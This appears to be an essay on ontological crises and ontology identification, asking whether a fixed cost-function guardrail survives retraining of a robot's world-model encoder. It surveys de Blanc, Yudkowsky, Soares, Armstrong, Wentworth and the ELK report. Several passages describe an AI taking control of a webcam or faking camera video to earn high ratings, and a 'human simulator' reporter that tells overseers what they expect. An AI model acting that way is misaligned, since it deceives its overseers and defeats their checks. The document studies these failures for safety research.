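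LeCun wants the cost to be immutable so that the agent doesn't drift towards bad behaviour. But locking the formula isn't enough if the agent's encoder keeps learning. The engineers would also have to stop the agent from influencing the labelled images, the refitting program and the decision to release an update.

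## The ontological-crisis problem and how far it applies

An encoder that keeps learning while its cost function stays fixed is a recent case of an older problem. An agent's ontology is the set of states or entities it uses to describe the world. If designers state the agent's goal in one ontology and the agent then adopts another, the goal may be undefined in the new one. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

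He gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them at all.

Stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings is one way to avoid the problem, since these stay the same whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world. A sensor reading is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may manipulate it. A guardrail that uses only raw sensors has the same weakness.

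### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. After each action, the model moves to a new state and produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old and new models have the same actions and sensor readings but different states.

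The agent's utility function U gives every old state a value. (Utility is a cost with the sign reversed.) To extend U to the new states, de Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so φᵢⱼ is the probability that new state j corresponds to old state i. The value of new state j is then the average

U_new(j) = φ₁ⱼU(1) + φ₂ⱼU(2) + …

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the two models work, and not on what anyone calls their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states exactly. To find φ, he adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give about the same result as predicting in the new model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings:

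ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀φ ≈ A₁

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The same should hold with the models exchanged. A search program then adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch small. De Blanc measures mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when one probability distribution is a poor approximation of another.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of the search was:

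| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old end locations match the new ones, and the new middle location is about equally likely to be old location 2 or 3. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

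The answer would have been less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand at old location 3. The same map gives new location 4 a value of 1 and the middle location a value of 0.496. The 0.496 depends only on how the two corridors fit together, so it isn't evidence that the person who set the goal would be half satisfied with the middle.

The translation also loses information. In the new model, a step to the right from the middle always leads to location 4. If the agent instead translates the middle location into the old model, predicts the step there and translates the result back, it gives location 4 a probability of 36% and the right end a probability of 50%.

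De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for this kind of model and takes too much computation for large ones, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models or an agent whose sensors change. The method therefore doesn't cover a latent state with hundreds of continuous numbers. He wanted to start a discussion. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader objected that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms is "highly premature". Another asked why he had chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on the order of the two distributions.

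### Finding diamonds in a world model

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it can be defined precisely as carbon atoms that are each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Since the meaning of the goal is clear, the remaining difficulty is connecting it to the agent's world model, a problem Yudkowsky calls ontology identification.

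The article *ontology identification* first considers AIXI, a theoretical agent that examines every program that could predict its sensor inputs. People can read such a program's predictions, but there is no general way to find out which part of it, if any, represents diamonds. Asking the agent for webcam images of diamonds doesn't help, because it could take control of the webcam and show it pictures.

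He then imagines an agent that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. Its programmers know how it represents carbon, so they can write a utility function that counts diamonds. When experiments reveal nuclear and quantum physics, the agent cannot represent them directly. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. The agent would then try to maximize the diamond in whatever universe contains that computer.

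The sensible reaction would be to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and keep the rest of the goal. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding and says nobody has proposed a formula for it. It can also require choices that physics doesn't settle. For example, carbon-14 has six protons like ordinary carbon but two extra neutrons, and whether it counts depends on what the goal was for. He compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, whose minds have some but not all of the parts of a human mind.

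Yudkowsky expects an agent to meet this problem long before it discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Retraining an encoder likewise changes the representation without any new physics.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a version that resembles a hard-wired guardrail more closely. Programmers label outcomes by how much diamond they contain, inspect the system's first world model, and hard-code a tool that finds the atoms in it. When the system develops a nuclear model, the tool may find no atoms in it. Every outcome would then seem to contain no diamond, so the system would be indifferent between them, and its actions would depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. Soares suggests that the system could use its better model to work out what the old labels referred to and reattach them.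 An engineer does a simple form of this when refitting a read-out on stored images.

A participant in another LessWrong discussion objected that some of these agents would never have an ontological crisis. If designers write an agent's utility function and its prior (the probabilities it starts with) in the same ontology, the agent can't abandon that ontology. When evidence doesn't fit, the agent will either become more and more confused or model the new phenomena in the old terms. Its utility function still applies, though perhaps no longer in the way its designers intended.

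This is right about Yudkowsky's atomic agent and about a robot with a frozen encoder, which has to represent its first forklift with the latent states it already has. A retrained encoder is different because the agent doesn't weigh old and new descriptions under one prior. Gradient descent overwrites the old encoder to reduce a training loss, whether or not the guardrail works with the new one. The old latent states are lost unless an engineer has saved a copy of the encoder. The robot therefore switches ontologies, as de Blanc's agent does, but through training rather than by its own choice.

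### One goal with several successors

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong ranked the possible outcomes of an ontological crisis by danger. He considers the danger low if the new ontology scrambles the goal so badly that nothing the agent does affects it. If the agent can still pursue the scrambled goal, he considers the danger very high, though people may notice that something has changed. He thinks the worst outcome is a goal that resembles the old one but contains many errors, because the change is hard to detect.

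A commenter replied that a completely scrambled goal could be just as dangerous in an agent of human ability, which would know that it benefits from keeping onlookers happy. A warehouse robot doesn't reason like this, so the point about detection still applies to guardrails. A guardrail that rewards driving towards people would fail within minutes of testing, but one that fails only for packers carrying ladders could pass every test and go unnoticed until there is an accident.

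Armstrong later gave a more formal account, which he calls model splintering. Suppose a new model describes situations with more features than the old one, and a map q turns each new description e into an old one by dropping the extra features. A new version R* of the old reward R must agree with it on the situations that the old model covered:

R*(e) = R(q(e))

The reward splinters if no simple version satisfies this condition, or if several do but disagree about situations that can occur in the new model.

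His example is a system that sorts red, smooth cubes from blue, furry eggs and gets a reward for each red object. When its model adds texture and shape, the reward could count red objects, smooth objects or cubes. Adding these features does no harm by itself, because all three counts give the same total if every object is one of the two original kinds. The totals would differ if the system met an object that mixed the features, such as a red, furry egg.

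Updating in small steps can hide the disagreement. Suppose every red object in the original examples is a cube. If the system first moves to a more varied world while still representing only colour, and adds shape later, "count the red objects" seems the obvious reading at each step. If it goes straight from the examples to the full model, "count the cubes" fits equally well. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the original training situations instead of with the previous version of the reward. For a guardrail, this means checking against the original labelled images after every update. He also suggests that an agent act more cautiously, or ask people, when its reward splinters.

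### Human concepts in a machine's model

De Blanc's agent has to translate between two models of its own, while John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, starts from the difference between a person's model and an AI's. In *The Pointers Problem*, he argues that human values depend on things people infer rather than observe directly. For example, we want a stranger to be happy, not just to look happy. But some of the things people infer don't exist. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, an AI that adopts that person's model will predict the world badly, and a better model won't contain anything for the value to refer to.

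The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the concepts in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks some concepts have counterparts. Trees, for example, form a repeating pattern, and studying one tree helps to predict others, so an AI with a very different model could still recognize the pattern. "Person" is probably a concept of this kind. "Submission to humans", one of the two guardrails LeCun considers essential, is less clearly one.

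The guardrail has this problem from the robot's first day, even if nobody ever retrains the encoder.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses the connection for a planner much like LeCun's. Its imaginary AI protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera would show after each possible plan and picks the plan whose video people would rate highest. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake image could get a perfect rating. But to predict that image correctly, the AI must have represented the tampering somewhere in its internal state. The researchers want to train a "reporter", a read-out that uses this information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

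People can label only the cases they understand, and two very different reporters would answer all of those correctly. The direct translator translates what the AI's model contains about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data has no reliable labels for those cases.

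Christiano and colleagues consider favouring the direct translator by penalizing complicated reporters. This can backfire if the AI's model is very large, because translating it may take a more complicated reporter than simulating a person does. They use "ontology identification" for the part of the problem that comes purely from the mismatch between the AI's model of the world and a human's, and they were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They think a deep disagreement about physics is unlikely and worry more about messy differences, in which parts of the AI's model match no human abstraction. In its announcement of the report, ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the two models.

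A guardrail trained on people's ratings of images could become a human simulator, which predicts whether a rater would see someone within a metre of the robot. If a plan takes the robot past a packer hidden behind a shelf, that guardrail might return zero even if the world model predicts that she is there.

For distance, a radio tag on the packer can supply the missing labels. The engineer can include images in which a shelf hides her but the tag still measures how far away she is. The two kinds of reporter give different answers on those images, so training can favour the right one.

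### Concepts that must carry over

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that some concepts are certain to survive a change of model. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with an unobserved variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. The variables may be completely different, but the theorem assumes that once you know either variable, X₁ gives you no further information about X₂. This condition is called mediation.

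By the theorem, Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, meaning that each of X₁ and X₂ alone is enough to determine it. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for a gas in equilibrium, because anyone can estimate it from any small portion of the gas, and once they know it, the molecules in one portion give no further information about those in a distant portion.

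To prove this, suppose Λ_A is redundant, so Alice can compute it from either X₁ or X₂ and always get the same result. Once we know Λ_B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are too. Since they are also always equal, they can't vary once Λ_B is known, so Λ_B determines Λ_A. For the other direction, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable can be a function of his in both cases only if it is redundant.

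The first half of the proof is more useful for guardrails because it doesn't assume that Alice's variable satisfies mediation. Suppose two cameras watch an aisle from opposite ends, and each image alone shows whether anyone is there. Whether someone is in the aisle is then redundant information. If an encoder's latent state accounts for everything the two images have in common, it must include this information, however much retraining has rearranged its coordinates.

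But a retrained encoder may not satisfy that condition. The encoder that kept the pole's motion but dropped the cart's position did not account for everything that successive images had in common. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than shows, that this kind of merging won't happen. Redundancy fails if a shelf hides the packer from one of the cameras. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that a natural latent doesn't always exist.

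The theorem also has an approximate version, for conditions that nearly hold. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. Seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the other. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

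That is a small error for a fact that is true about half the time, but not for a rare one. If someone is within a metre of the robot in one image out of a thousand, the total uncertainty about this fact is only about 0.011 bits, so a latent state with no information about it would still meet a bound of 0.12 bits. The approximate theorem would have to hold with much smaller errors to be useful for rare dangers.

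### Which kinds of drift are ontological crises

A 2016 thesis from the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for many problems that need different methods. The four ways in which retraining can change a latent state support this view, since only some of them resemble de Blanc's crisis:

| Change | Old state computable from the new one? | New state computable from the old one? | What the engineer has to do |
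|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Yes | Yes | Find the map between them |
| Rescaling | Yes | Yes | Find the map between them |
| Merging | No | Yes | Recover the lost information |
| Splitting | Yes | No | Decide how the goal treats the new distinction |

Rotating or rescaling a latent space changes only its coordinates, so the latent state keeps the same information and can be translated in both directions. Retraining an encoder can replace a model with another of the same structure, a case de Blanc thought might seem irrelevant because an agent has no need to do this. The result is easier to repair than de Blanc's corridor example, because he had to infer from the models' structure which states corresponded, while an engineer can run the same images through both encoders and pair the latent states.

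Merging several old states into one new state is a change of ontology, but an unusual one for this literature. De Blanc, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss agents whose new model is more accurate than the old one, whereas a retrained encoder may predict better on average while losing information the guardrail needs. De Blanc's map would then have to spread the new state over the old ones and average their utilities.

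Splitting is the closest parallel. The old state can still be computed from the new one, so de Blanc's formula can assign values. If two new states correspond to the same old state, both get its value. Carbon-14 would count as carbon because the old model didn't distinguish it from other carbon. This is a reasonable default, but it decides what the goal covers without anyone having considered what it should cover.

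Trained networks can draw distinctions that their labels lack. *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for them by making a yes-or-no classifier sort its inputs into subclasses before it answered. This method showed that the internal states of the language models BERT and ELMo separated large numbers from small ones, although the standard labels did not. An engineer could use a similar method to look for subclasses within a detector's "person" category.

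### A crisis without an error message

De Blanc's agent can detect the problem because its utility function has no value for the new states, and it can't plan until it has translated the function. A guardrail on a latent state gives no such signal, because a linear read-out returns a result for any list of numbers of the right length, whatever they represent. After retraining, the planner therefore keeps running with the wrong costs.

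Soares's atom-finding tool is an intermediate case. It finds nothing and produces no error, but an agent indifferent to almost everything is likely to behave strangely enough for people to notice.

Checking whether the latent states look unusual may not help either. If they follow a standard Gaussian, as LeWM's training encourages, rotating them changes neither their distribution nor that of a linear read-out's results. The guardrail would therefore raise its cost as often as before, but at the wrong times. An engineer would have to compare individual results with measured distances to notice the error.

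The engineer can, however, make the failure visible. They could store the encoder's version number with the guardrail fitted to it, and program the planner to run only with that version. Every update would then stop the robot until somebody had refitted or translated the guardrail. If the encoder learns continuously, the engineer would have to release its changes in batches. A changed version number shows only that a check is due, not whether the new encoder has split a concept.

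### Splitting the concept of a person

Suppose the warehouse robot's old encoder has one number for "person", which is 1 for anything with a human shape and 0 for anything else. The guardrail multiplies this number by max(0, 1 − d), where d is the distance to the thing. After retraining, the encoder instead has three numbers, which indicate whether the thing has a human shape, whether it is a living body, and whether someone is there who can respond.

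The labelled images show only packers, for whom all three numbers are 1, and pallets, for which all three are 0. A refitted read-out

p = w₁ · shape + w₂ · body + w₃ · response

therefore fits every label as long as the three weights add up to 1. Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero would make each of them 1/3. The warehouse then gets a lifelike dummy for safety training and a screen on wheels, through which a manager talks to the staff from home. One day a packer also faints and a tarpaulin falls over her.

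| In the aisle | Shape | Body | Response | Old encoder | Refitted read-out | If the aim is to prevent injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packer at work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pallet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lifelike dummy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Manager on a screen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Unconscious packer under a tarpaulin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

With a guardrail weight of 10, passing the working packer at half a metre costs 5 units, so the robot takes a detour that costs 2. Passing the dummy, the screen or the unconscious packer at that distance costs only about 1.7 each, so the robot drives past all three. Translating the new states into the old ones would not protect the unconscious packer either, and the robot would detour around the dummy because the old encoder took it for a person.

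More images of working packers and pallets wouldn't help, because they fit all these versions equally well, so somebody has to decide what the guardrail is for. A participant in the discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* asks where the information about our values would come from if a system could settle new cases from a narrow set of labels. One reply is that it comes from assuming that the concept has a true boundary.

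If the guardrail is meant to prevent injuries, the engineer can label the dummy and the screen as 0. The weights then have to be 0, 1 and 0, and the unconscious packer gets full protection even though no label covers her. The split makes a better guardrail possible, because the old encoder could not distinguish her from a pallet.

Suppose the managers instead want the robot to keep its distance from the screen too, so the engineer labels it 1 and the dummy 0. The only weights that fit are now 0, 0 and 1, and the guardrail gives the unconscious packer no protection. To protect both the packer and the screen, the engineer needs a read-out that can represent "either", such as the larger of the body and response numbers, and a label for a case like hers.

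This example has three numbers with known meanings, but a real latent state has hundreds of unnamed ones, and labelled images don't cover many combinations of their values. Soares proposes that a system should find the distinctions its labels don't cover and ask people about them. But he warns that it might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about differences in elevation, and not ask whether brains matter until the programmers have lost interest.
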